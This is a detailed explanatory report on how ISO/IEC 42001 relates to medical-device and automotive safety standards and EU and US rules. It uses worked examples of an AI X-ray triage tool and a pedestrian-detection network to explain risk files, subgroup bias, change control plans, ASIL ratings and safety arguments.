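ISO 13485 covers whatever a device maker does that could affect its devices, from buying components to answering complaints. Its clauses on design matter most for software. The company must write down what the software has to do, verify the finished version against that description, validate it for its intended use, and assess every later change before introducing it. The company must also control its suppliers and report certain incidents to regulators. ISO/IEC 42001 has only optional controls on some of these subjects. Under ISO 13485, by contrast, a company can skip a design or production requirement only if it doesn't apply to the company's devices or activities, or if the law allows the exclusion.

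ISO/IEC 42001 also covers AI that isn't part of a device. Suppose the X-ray company uses one AI program to sort incoming complaints and another to screen job applicants. ISO 13485 requires the company to validate the complaint sorter, because that program is part of the quality system, but doesn't cover the applicant screener. With ISO/IEC 42001, the company could manage both programs under one AI policy, with a named person responsible for each and an assessment of how they affect people.

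The two standards also have slightly different aims. ISO 13485 requires a company to keep its quality system effective, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires continual improvement. This difference hardly matters in the EU, where device law already requires makers to improve their quality systems continually. Merging the two sets of procedures is more troublesome, because ISO 13485 still uses an older chapter structure.

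### ISO 14971 and the risk file

Under ISO 14971, top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the company writes its criteria into a plan before it analyses the device. If a risk is too high, the company must first consider a safer design, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings and training. So if a better model would prevent missed collapsed lungs, the X-ray company can't go straight to a warning in the manual. The company then weighs all the remaining risk against the device's benefits, and after launch it keeps collecting information that could change that judgement.

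ISO/IEC 42001 does not require this order of remedies or a final decision on whether a particular device is safe enough to sell. It adds attention to consequences other than injury, such as loss of privacy or unequal treatment.

### IEC 62304 and the software

IEC 62304 sets out the steps for building software, from planning and requirements through design, coding and testing to release. It covers maintenance, including how the company handles reported problems and tracks versions. It also has rules for components the company didn't develop under this process, known as software of unknown provenance.

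The software's safety class determines how much of this a company has to do. Class A is for software that can't lead to an unacceptable risk, class B for software that could cause a non-serious injury, and class C for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Only class C requires a detailed design for every software unit. A missed collapsed lung can kill, so the X-ray tool starts in class C. It could move to a lower class if a measure outside the software, such as a radiologist reading every image within a set time, reduced the risk far enough.

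To set the software's safety class, the company must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. The Johner Institute notes that manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption is only for deciding the class. In the risk file, the company can still use the miss rate it has measured.

IEC 62304 works best for faults that a programmer can find and fix. A trained model can miss a collapsed lung even when its code runs as written, because the weakness is in what the model learned. ISO/IEC 42001's optional controls on data and monitoring address part of this problem.

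A second edition of IEC 62304 is still years away. The current text dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. An earlier attempt at a second edition was withdrawn around the start of 2022, and the current working group received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected another committee draft within weeks, a final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, while the official forecast was October 2028.

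According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft would replace classes A, B and C with two levels. The lower level essentially corresponds to class A and the upper level to classes B and C. The German committee is discussing whether manufacturers could in effect keep the distinction between B and C through their own development plans.

The new edition of IEC 62304 will do little to address AI. The draft scope in BSI's *Medical device software* includes health software with AI, but excludes data quality and the validation of an AI's "emergent characteristics", or behaviour that comes from training rather than explicit instructions. Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* advertises a webinar in which Christian Kaestner, who is helping to draft the standard, explains why AI will not be a significant part of it. Device makers will need other documents to cover the model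 and its data.

### The documents on machine learning and data

In 2022, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, published the first guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. MedTech Intelligence reported that AAMI and BSI jointly published a revised version in 2023, as AAMI TIR34971 and BS/AAMI 34971. ISO (2026) published the international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026.

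ISO/TS 24971-2 explains what each clause of ISO 14971 involves for a machine-learning device, without adding requirements. The final draft from CEN (2026) recommends that the company set the tool's performance targets before development, so that disappointing test results can't influence them. If the company can't estimate the probability of a harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. It should also consider "silent" failures, which give the user no sign that anything went wrong. For example, if the tool misses a collapsed lung, the image stays in the ordinary queue.

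NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the published text for its 15-row table of hazards and possible remedies, which covers subjects such as biased data and users' excessive trust. NSF's main criticism is that the guidance names concerns but rarely explains how to measure them. For example, it mentions sample sizes and monitoring for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) but doesn't develop either.

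Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/TS 24971-2 excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear because such models also fit the document's own definition of machine learning. If the X-ray company adapted a large general-purpose model to classify images, it would have to decide for itself whether ISO/TS 24971-2 applied and justify its decision in the risk file.

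IEC PAS 63621, from March 2026, covers the data used to train, validate and test a model in a medical device. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which the IEC automatically withdraws after four years. According to IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), the maker first sets requirements for its data, then plans, acquires, prepares and supplies the data, and eventually takes it out of use. Preparation includes removing patients' identities, deciding what goes into each dataset, and labelling the data. If the data fails a quality check, the maker must find out whether the data or the process for improving it was at fault.

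The specification lists 17 characteristics of good data, including completeness, traceability and representativeness. It defines data quality by the manufacturer's own requirements, so a manufacturer that sets low requirements could meet them with poor data. Like ISO 14971, it relies on the manufacturer to set sensible limits and on an assessor to challenge them. It also assumes the manufacturer already has a quality system suitable for medical devices, so it can't replace ISO 13485.

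| Document | What it adds to ISO/IEC 42001 | What ISO/IEC 42001 adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Design controls, complaint handling and reports to regulators | AI used outside the device, and an AI policy |
| ISO 14971 | A decision on whether one device is safe enough | Consequences other than injury or damage |
| IEC 62304 | Detailed steps for building and changing software | Controls on data and on the system in operation |
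| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Hazards of machine learning in medical devices | Coverage of language models and generative AI |
| IEC PAS 63621 | A step-by-step process for medical data | An impact assessment that can show which groups the data must represent |

### A risk file that hides a weak subgroup

An example with invented numbers shows how a risk file differs from an impact assessment. Suppose hospitals run 200,000 scans a year through the X-ray tool, and 1%, or 2,000, show a collapsed lung. The tool misses 5% of these, or 100 cases. If a tenth of the misses lead to serious harm, 10 patients are seriously harmed each year, or one for every 20,000 scans. The company decided beforehand to accept up to one in 10,000, so the risk is within its limit.

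Suppose patients over 80 account for 10% of the scans and 10% of the collapsed lungs, and the tool misses 15% of the collapsed lungs in this group. The overall miss rate can still be 5%, because the tool does better on everyone else.

| Per year | All patients | Over 80 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 200,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Collapsed lungs | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 100 | 30 | 70 |
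| Miss rate | 5% | 15% | 3.9% |
| Patients seriously harmed | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Serious harm per scan | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 25,700 |

A risk file with a single entry for "missed collapsed lung" would contain only the first column, and the risk would count as acceptable. An impact assessment that compared groups would show that the tool is almost four times as likely to miss a collapsed lung in a patient over 80.

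ISO 14971 should also catch this if the company applies it properly. The standard requires the company to identify foreseeable hazardous situations, and CEN's draft warns that software trained on data from specific patient groups can perform differently in others. If the company gives patients over 80 their own entry and divides the three harmed patients by the 20,000 scans in that group, the risk is one in 6,700 scans, which is over the limit. Dividing by all 200,000 scans would wrongly give one in 67,000, and splitting the entry would then make the problem look smaller.

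However, under ISO 14971 the risk to older patients would be unacceptable only because it is too high, not because it is unequal. If the company accepted serious harm in one in 5,000 scans, the risk would be acceptable for every group and the fourfold difference would remain. ISO/IEC 42001 wouldn't forbid the difference either. It requires the company to assess the impact and consider the result in its risk assessment, but sets no maximum gap between groups.

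CEN's draft notes that a manufacturer can restrict the intended use when performance differs between groups, but the restriction can create its own fairness problem. If the company excluded patients over 80, the failing entry would disappear from the risk file, but so would the tool's benefit to those patients. It currently moves 170 of their 200 collapsed-lung cases to the front of the queue, and after the restriction it would move none. Some of those patients could be harmed by the longer wait, so the company should compare the restriction with retraining the model or having a radiologist read older patients' images sooner.

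The gap is also harder to detect than it appears from the table. A test set with 200 collapsed lungs would contain only about 20 from patients over 80. If the tool missed three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from roughly 5% to 36%, too wide to tell whether the problem was serious or almost absent. The company would need to collect extra images from older patients, beyond their usual share of scans.

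CEN's draft describes another test for bias, in which the company changes the age or gender in a patient's record and checks whether the diagnosis changes. This test suits software that uses those details. It would reveal little about a tool that takes only the image as input, so for that tool the company has to compare miss rates between patient groups directly.

### Using device law and the AI Act together

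The official EU guidance on combining the two laws is MDCG 2025-6, whose text OpenRegulatory reproduces. The AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, both made up of member state representatives, endorsed it in June 2025. It isn't legally binding, and its dates are outdated because of the 2026 amendments. It gives August 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for devices, but the correct date is now August 2028.

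The guidance treats the two laws as complementary. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, describe device law as the more specific rule and the AI Act as the general one. This doesn't mean that device law overrides the AI Act. Under the guidance, the X-ray company has to comply with both in full, although it can use one set of technical documents and one quality system for both.

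The guidance is more specific about bias than ISO 14971. It calls for datasets that sufficiently represent the intended patients by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, and for companies to identify subgroups in which the model may underperform. It also states that the AI Act requires action against biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, even if nobody is injured. The X-ray company would therefore have to examine the gap for patients over 80 whether or not it used ISO/IEC 42001.

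Device law also requires a clinical evaluation, which the AI Act doesn't explicitly require. The evaluation has to show that the tool is safe and that its results are clinically relevant. For the X-ray company, this could mean showing that the software recognises collapsed lungs and that radiologists review those X-rays sooner.

The AI Act adds automatic event logs and stronger requirements for human oversight. But according to the guidance, letting a person intervene is not always safer. For example, a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow intervention in a critical part of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to decide in its risk assessment when intervention is safe for the patient and design the device accordingly, which avoids a possible conflict between the oversight and safety requirements.

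The guidance also resolves a possible overlap between Annex I and Annex III of the AI Act. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and a tool that moves urgent X-rays up the queue could arguably be one of them. Under the guidance, a company whose medical device falls under both annexes follows Annex I alone. The X-ray company would then use the device assessment with a notified body, and presumably keep the later start date of August 2028.

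For classes IIa and IIb, the middle risk classes in device law, the notified body may examine a representative sample of a company's devices, rather than every technical file, before it issues a certificate. The guidance keeps these sampling rules for AI. A company with several similar AI tools could therefore sell some of them before an outside assessor has examined their data or test results in detail.

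In-house tools get even less outside scrutiny. If a hospital builds the X-ray software for its own use and meets the conditions in device law, no notified body has to assess the software, so the guidance doesn't classify it as high-risk. The same algorithm could be high-risk if a company sold it. The guidance acknowledges that in-house devices carry inherent risks and says further advice on them will follow.

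### Retraining a device that has already been approved

Approval applies to the version of a device that was reviewed, but a model's accuracy can fall as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. If every retraining needs a new review, the company may keep an outdated model for longer than is good for patients, but if it can retrain freely, nobody outside the company checks whether the new version is worse.

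A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The manufacturer describes future changes and the tests that each new version must pass, and the regulator reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

In the United States, a 2022 law explicitly authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept such plans, though the agency had already accepted some. The FDA's August 2025 guidance covers AI software on all three main routes to the US market, according to MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide. A device's labelling must tell users that the device has a plan and which changes the company has made under it. The FDA has also agreed on five guiding principles with its Canadian and British counterparts, according to the MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*.

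The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, finalised a document on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) on 6 August 2026. According to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), a plan should describe each change and the reason for it, explain how the manufacturer will test the changes and inform users, and assess the impact of the changes.

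A hypothetical plan for the X-ray tool might let the company retrain the model twice a year on new images from hospitals that already use it. Each new version would have to miss no more than 5% of collapsed lungs overall and no more than 8% in patients over 80, without raising more false alarms than the current version. If it failed any of these tests, hospitals would keep using the current version. The plan should also explain how to return to the old version if problems appear after release. CEN's draft recommends checking that going back doesn't introduce new risks, since hospital systems may have changed in the meantime.

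Such a plan could not cover a new purpose, so the company would need a new review if it wanted the tool to find broken ribs as well, or to replace the radiologist's reading. Al-Faruque reports that changing the plan itself will also usually require new authorisation. Including a plan makes the first submission more work for both the company and the regulator, and a plan that one country accepts may not be valid in another.

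The EU has part of this system, because a change planned in the initial assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. For devices that keep learning after sale, MDCG 2025-6 adds that such a change shouldn't count as a change to the certified device under device law either. It is less clear that this advice covers the X-ray company, which retrains its model in batches and sells a fixed version in between. The advice is also non-binding, so the company should agree on its plan with the notified body before relying on the advice.

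In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change control plans to device law, in the same proposal that would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes a manufacturer can make without telling them, changes it must report to them, and changes they must approve first. Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would agree on a plan. The law firm warns that manufacturers might not benefit immediately, because notified bodies would first have to revise their procedures and possibly their contracts.

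ISO/IEC 42001 can help a company run such a plan because it requires monitoring, clear responsibilities and a response to failures, but certification does not authorize the company to change a device.

### What the FDA requires and recognises

ISO 13485 became part of US law on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's revised quality rule for device makers took effect. The rule incorporates the 2016 edition of the standard by reference and adds some requirements. The X-ray company can therefore use largely the same quality system in Europe and the United States. It must still accept FDA inspections, because the agency doesn't treat an ISO 13485 certificate as a substitute.

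ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable place in the FDA's quality rule. But the FDA keeps a separate list of recognised standards, and a manufacturer can declare in its application that a device conforms to one of them. The FDA warns that conformity may not always be enough to base a decision on. Recognition is therefore weaker than the EU's presumption of conformity, although it can save a company from justifying its choice of method.

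The FDA has recognised AI documents about medical devices, including AAMI's 2022 guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. An AAMI adviser quoted by TechNation described that guidance as the first AI-focused document on the FDA's list of recognised standards. AAMI later announced that the FDA had also recognised its 2025 report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices, which, like the 2022 guidance, is not a management-system standard.

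A company that wants to cite ISO/IEC 42001 should check the FDA's list of recognized consensus standards when it applies, because the FDA adds and removes standards. Epstein Becker Green's *CDRH Recognition of Consensus Standards Appears to Overlook Software* counted 1,671 standards on the list on 20 September 2024 and 1,552 three weeks later. Even if ISO/IEC 42001 were on the list, the FDA would need test results for the device.

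### Is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate worth it for a device maker?

The Johner Institute is sceptical of ISO/IEC 42001. It considers the requirements sensible but often too generic to put into practice directly, and says there is little experience so far of what auditors will test. Some requirements repeat those of other management standards, and terms such as "risk" mean something different in device law. Meeting the standard is also not enough to meet the legal requirements for developing AI-based devices. The institute estimates that implementation takes 9 to 18 months, plus the time for certification, and can require one or more person-years of internal work.

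The Johner Institute ranks ISO/IEC 42001 last among its priorities for device makers, after device law, the AI Act and more specific AI standards. It ranks its own guideline, or a questionnaire based on it, second, ahead of the AI Act, which it says the guideline already covers. The institute also sells consulting and training, so it has a commercial interest in this order. But its main objections to ISO/IEC 42001 don't depend on that interest. The European Commission's science service also found that the standard doesn't fit the AI Act, and ISO 13485 already covers many of the same organisational requirements.

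Several companies in the industry have chosen to get the certificate. The ICE Community reports that Viz.ai, which makes disease-detection software, presents its certificate as a way to formalise how it governs AI from design to monitoring. Subtle Medical, which makes imaging software, also has a certificate, which 24x7 describes as a sign of a robust system that outsiders can audit. These are the companies' own accounts, and they offer no evidence that certification made a device safer.

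The case for ISO 42001 certification is different for suppliers. ISO 13485 requires device makers to evaluate their suppliers, and an independent audit of how a supplier manages AI can save some of that work. MedTech Spectrum's *Greenlight Guru Achieves ISO 42001 Certification for AI Management System* describes a company that sells quality management and clinical data software to device makers, and whose certificate covers the AI in all three of its products. A device maker could similarly argue that its own certificate saves hospitals work, particularly if their tenders ask for one.

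The Johner Institute also gives ISO/IEC 42001 a higher priority for organisations whose own use of AI is highly relevant. A device maker with dozens of AI programs in its offices, laboratories and customer service may not know who uses which program or for what purpose, and ISO 13485 wouldn't always require it to find out. The company could get most of the benefit of ISO/IEC 42001 without a certificate by adding an inventory of its AI, an impact assessment and a few suitable controls to its existing quality system.

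A company whose main concern is selling devices in the EU has less reason to seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification now that EN 18286 has been cited. The X-ray company would get more legal value from first adding EN 18286 to its ISO 13485 system, and could still seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate later if its customers asked for one.

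## What must a carmaker using AI satisfy?

A carmaker needs approval from a public authority, whereas a device maker takes its product to a notified body. Under EU type approval, the manufacturer presents a vehicle of the type it wants to sell, and a testing organisation called a technical service checks it against many rules. If the vehicle passes, one member state's authority issues a certificate that the other member states accept. Many of the technical rules come from a UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29).

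Three ISO documents guide the engineering behind the application. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but performs inadequately. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, extends both to AI. Carmakers usually follow these documents to produce the safety evidence that an authority examines, and they write them into contracts with suppliers. Type approval doesn't require any of the three.

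Suppose a carmaker trains a neural network to recognise pedestrians in images from a front camera. If the network detects someone in the car's path and the driver doesn't react, the car brakes by itself.

### What the approval test measures

UN Regulation No. 152 sets the rules for emergency braking in cars and vans, and the Australian Government's consultation draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces its text. In the pedestrian test, a child-sized dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 20, about 40 and 60 km/h. The car must avoid the dummy when approaching at up to 40 km/h, but when approaching at 60 km/h it may hit the dummy at up to 35 km/h.

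The smallest pedestrian test programme has 12 runs, two for each combination of three speeds and two load conditions. If one run of a pair fails, the carmaker may repeat it once, as long as no more than 10% of all pedestrian runs fail. With 12 runs, the car can therefore fail once and still pass. Even 12 successes in a row are weak evidence that the network detects pedestrians reliably, because a system that missed 22% of them would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

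The test conditions are also favourable. The light must be at least 2,000 lux, which means daylight, and the dummy must be alone and in full view. According to the regulation, cars can't achieve the required performance in all conditions. The system must not switch itself off outside the listed conditions, however. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this in its documentation, and the technical service may run extra tests. In September 2025, Germany proposed work on pedestrian braking at night, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

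Regulation No. 152 requires that the driver be able to interrupt automatic emergency braking through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator hard. A cross-sector rule that a person must always be able to cancel an AI system's action would therefore not conflict with this requirement. A conflict is more likely in a car without a driver.

### Rating the hazard under ISO 26262

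Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard from a malfunction on three scales.

| Scale | What it measures | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S0 to S3) | How badly people could be hurt | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E0 to E4) | How often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous | E4: on almost every drive, or more than 10% of driving time |
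| Controllability (C0 to C3) | Whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% of people could |

The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result as long as none is zero. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the highest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

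The hazard here is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The collision could kill, so severity is S3. Cars meet pedestrians on almost every drive through a town, so exposure is E4. Controllability depends on whether someone can step in. In a driverless taxi nobody can, so controllability is C3 and the total is 10, or ASIL D. In an ordinary car the driver should be watching the road and can brake, so the carmaker might justify C2 or C1, which would give ASIL C or B respectively.

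As with the X-ray tool, the rating depends on the intended purpose, even if both vehicles use the same network and camera. A supplier that develops the detector before it knows which vehicle will use it therefore has to assume a rating. The opposite malfunction, in which the car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, needs its own rating because the car behind could run into it.

ASIL D requires the strictest design and test methods in the standard, and reviewers who are independent of the department that developed the system. It also sets a target of less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Engineers calculate this figure from the known failure rates of chips, connectors and other parts rather than measuring it by driving. Typical faults in the pedestrian system would be a memory error that alters one of the network's parameters, a broken camera cable, or a programming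 mistake that swaps left and right.

### Why a missed pedestrian is usually not a fault

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van at dusk. The car's neural network gives the image a score of 0.42, and the car brakes only above 0.5, so it doesn't brake. Every chip works, the code contains no mistake, and the same image would produce the same score tomorrow.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. The network had no abnormal condition, so it had no fault under this definition. The regulation separates "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any system fault. Its first example of such a hazard is a false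 or missed detection. EU law thus makes much the same distinction as the one between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

Protections against hardware faults may not catch a neural network's mistakes. A common protection is to run the same calculation on two processors and compare the results. If both processors run the same network on the same image and the network misses a pedestrian, the results will match and the comparison won't reveal the error.

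A network's failure to detect a pedestrian is usually, but not always, outside ISO 26262. If a software bug had discarded all the night-time images before training, for example, the network would still run in the car without a fault, but the cause of the failure would be an ordinary development error of the kind ISO 26262 is meant to prevent.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. The carmaker looks for conditions that trigger bad performance, such as dusk, dark clothing and parked vans. It tests known hazardous scenarios and improves the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. It also has to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, for instance through long test drives or randomly varied simulations. ISO 21448 assigns no ASIL to these hazards, so the carmaker sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria.

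To protect the pedestrian at dusk, the carmaker could add a radar or an infrared camera, or make the car drive more slowly in poor light. It could also lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. The car would then detect the pedestrian in the dark coat, but it would also brake more often for shadows and road signs. Regulation No. 152 requires carmakers to avoid emergency braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision, so the carmaker can't solve the problem by lowering the threshold alone.

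### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions in AI and extends ISO 21448 to cover AI's inadequate performance. It applies to a pedestrian detector and also to an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to the engine unit, because that standard is meant for functions whose safety depends on awareness of the surroundings.

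The document leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. They might decide that the car must stop for any pedestrian it can physically avoid. The AI team then has to turn this into requirements for the network and its training data. For example, the team has to specify the distance at which the network must recognise a half-hidden small child, and what data would teach it to do so.

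ISO/PAS 8800 also provides a cause-and-effect model for tracing an error to its source. For example, a car may have failed to brake for a person because the network's score was too low. That may have happened because the training set contained few half-hidden people at dusk, which nobody had specified it should include. The team would then start by correcting the data specification. If it only added images of people in dark coats, the training set could still lack people with umbrellas.

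The document is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of an entire automated driving system. One annex applies ISO/PAS 8800's approach to such systems. The driverless taxi would need a standard this broad, because a good pedestrian detector is of little use if the planning software reacts too late.

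### The cross-sector report on AI in safety functions

Other industries also want to use AI in functions that protect people, such as stopping a robot arm when a worker comes near. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers such functions in any sector. It sorts AI by how directly the AI takes part in the safety function and how well existing safety standards fit the technology. Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate set of methods is known.

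A simple formula with a few fitted parameters could belong in Class I. The pedestrian network most plausibly belongs in Class II, because engineers can't check its parameters line by line but have other ways to build confidence in it. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's ideas on safety properties, testing and redundant designs to road vehicles. It doesn't explicitly use the classes, but it notes that ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology and that this corresponds to Class I.

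ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it or breach it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike most of ISO/IEC 42001, those requirements would concern the product itself. That could make the series much more useful to a safety engineer, but it could also contradict a sector standard more easily.

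### How many hours of testing would be enough?

A carmaker might hope to avoid these questions by driving until the numbers speak for themselves. Suppose the system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of no failure in *T* hours is then e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, the carmaker needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5%:

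T = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Showing a failure rate of one in 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to drive that long. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours.

ISO 26262's figure of one in 100 million is for random hardware failures, and the carmaker could reasonably choose a different target for missed pedestrians. If the target were one in a million hours, the same 1,000 cars would need only about four months. But the result would apply only to the version of the network in those cars, on similar roads and in similar weather. Months of driving in southern Spain would be poor evidence of how the network performs in a Finnish winter, and retraining the network could raise or lower the failure rate.

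Simulation can produce far more test hours, but the carmaker then has to show that the network responds to simulated pedestrians as it does to real ones. Regulation No. 152 lets manufacturers replace some track tests with virtual ones if at least 30% of the required tests are physical. According to a footnote, the drafters expect to reduce this share as they gain experience.

### Why the standards call for a safety argument

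No practical test can show on its own that the AI is safe enough, so the carmaker has to combine several kinds of evidence and explain why together they are sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800 calls the result an assurance argument, and many engineers call it a safety case. ISO also justifies this approach by saying that AI has so many uses in vehicles, and changes so quickly, that no single document could set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk.

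The safety argument starts with a main claim, for example that the driverless taxi poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in the city where it operates. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence. In this example, they are that the data covers the pedestrians found in that city, that the network meets its targets on images it has never processed before, that a second sensor catches most of what the camera misses, and that the company would notice if performance declined. The company must also state the argument's assumptions, such as a maximum speed of 50 km/h.

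Splitting the claim this way can greatly reduce the testing. Suppose the camera and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Testing the combined system to that level would take about three million encounters without a miss, compared with about 3,000 for each sensor tested separately.

The saving depends entirely on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy rain accounts for 1% of encounters and that each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians in it. Each sensor could still miss only one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but both would miss the same pedestrian about 25 times in a million encounters. Testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal this. Independence would appear in the argument as an assumption that needs its own evidence, so an assessor would at least know to check it.

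A safety argument can be persuasive but wrong, particularly when the people who wrote it work for the company that wants to sell the car. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore has sections on evaluating the argument and on re-evaluating it periodically while the vehicles are in use. The worked example in ISO's August 2024 draft has separate checks for the assumptions, the reasoning and the evidence. This makes weak points easier to find, but much depends on the reviewer's skill and independence.

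EU law has moved in the same direction. In its 2022 regulation, the European Commission says automated driving systems are too complex to assess with performance tests alone, so manufacturers must also supply documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. The regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation.

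### ISO/PAS 8800 compared with ISO/IEC 42001

A carmaker might buy its pedestrian-detection network from a supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers many of the same subjects as ISO/PAS 8800, but ISO/PAS 8800 addresses each one in terms of danger on the road.

| Subject | ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A safety analysis of the dataset, then its requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance | Five optional controls on how the organisation manages data |
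| Monitoring | Field data, evaluation of risk on the road, and retraining with new validation and approval | Checks on the management system, with an optional control on monitoring AI in operation |
| Responsibility | Safety management for the AI in a vehicle | Roles across the organisation, with optional controls on suppliers and customers |
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989, unless it conflicts with a safety definition | ISO/IEC 22989 and its own definitions |

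An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might check that the supplier records where its images come from and has criteria for their quality. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the supplier would also have to ask how a weakness in the dataset could lead to a collision. If only 40 of two million images showed someone in a wheelchair, a system trained on them could fail to detect wheelchair users, even if the supplier's records were perfect.

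Both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC 42001 expect the supplier to act on problems that appear after sale. But retraining the network may require the carmaker to get a new decision from the approval authority. Under Regulation No. 152, the manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type with regard to its emergency braking, and the authority either extends the approval or asks for more tests. ISO/PAS 8800 includes re-approval among the steps that follow retraining. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent step, as it isn't specific to products that need approval.

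Several companies usually split responsibility in a car project. ISO 26262 requires a carmaker and its supplier to agree on who does each safety task and who delivers which documents. ISO/IEC 42001's control on allocating responsibilities could help the supplier organise its side of the agreement, but it wouldn't determine who checks, for example, that the camera's position on a particular car suits the network.

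ISO/IEC 22989 provides a shared vocabulary, so engineers and auditors can use terms such as "machine learning" in the same sense. The exception for safety definitions matters because "risk" still means something different in the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 file than in the vehicle's safety file.

### Where the certificate helps a supplier

For a carmaker choosing between suppliers, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is some evidence that a supplier knows which AI it has, assigns responsibility for it and follows up on problems. The certificate can shorten the carmaker's own audit but can't replace it, because certificates differ in their scope and in the controls behind them. It also doesn't replace IATF 16949, the automotive quality certificate that carmakers commonly expect.

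Under EU type-approval rules, a manufacturer of fully automated vehicles must have a safety management system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) also requires the manufacturer to have arrangements with suppliers and other partners to make sure their work meets the system's requirements. These arrangements may include contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system. The regulation's articles don't mention ISO/IEC 42001, but a supplier certified to that standard could offer its procedures as part of the evidence.

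An AI management certificate proves nothing about the vehicle. Two suppliers could both be certified even if one's network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 at dusk and the other's misses one in 50. The certificate also has no bearing on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), on whether the camera and radar fail together, or on whether the car stops for a pedestrian dummy in a test.

### How the AI Act reaches vehicles

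The *EU AI Act* lists motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I, so its high-risk rules apply to the pedestrian network only through vehicle law. Article 109 of the Act amends Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the EU's general safety law for vehicles, whose Article 11 covers automated driving. Under the amendment, the Act's technical requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under Article 11. Article 107 of the Act adds a similar instruction to Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the framework law on type approval.

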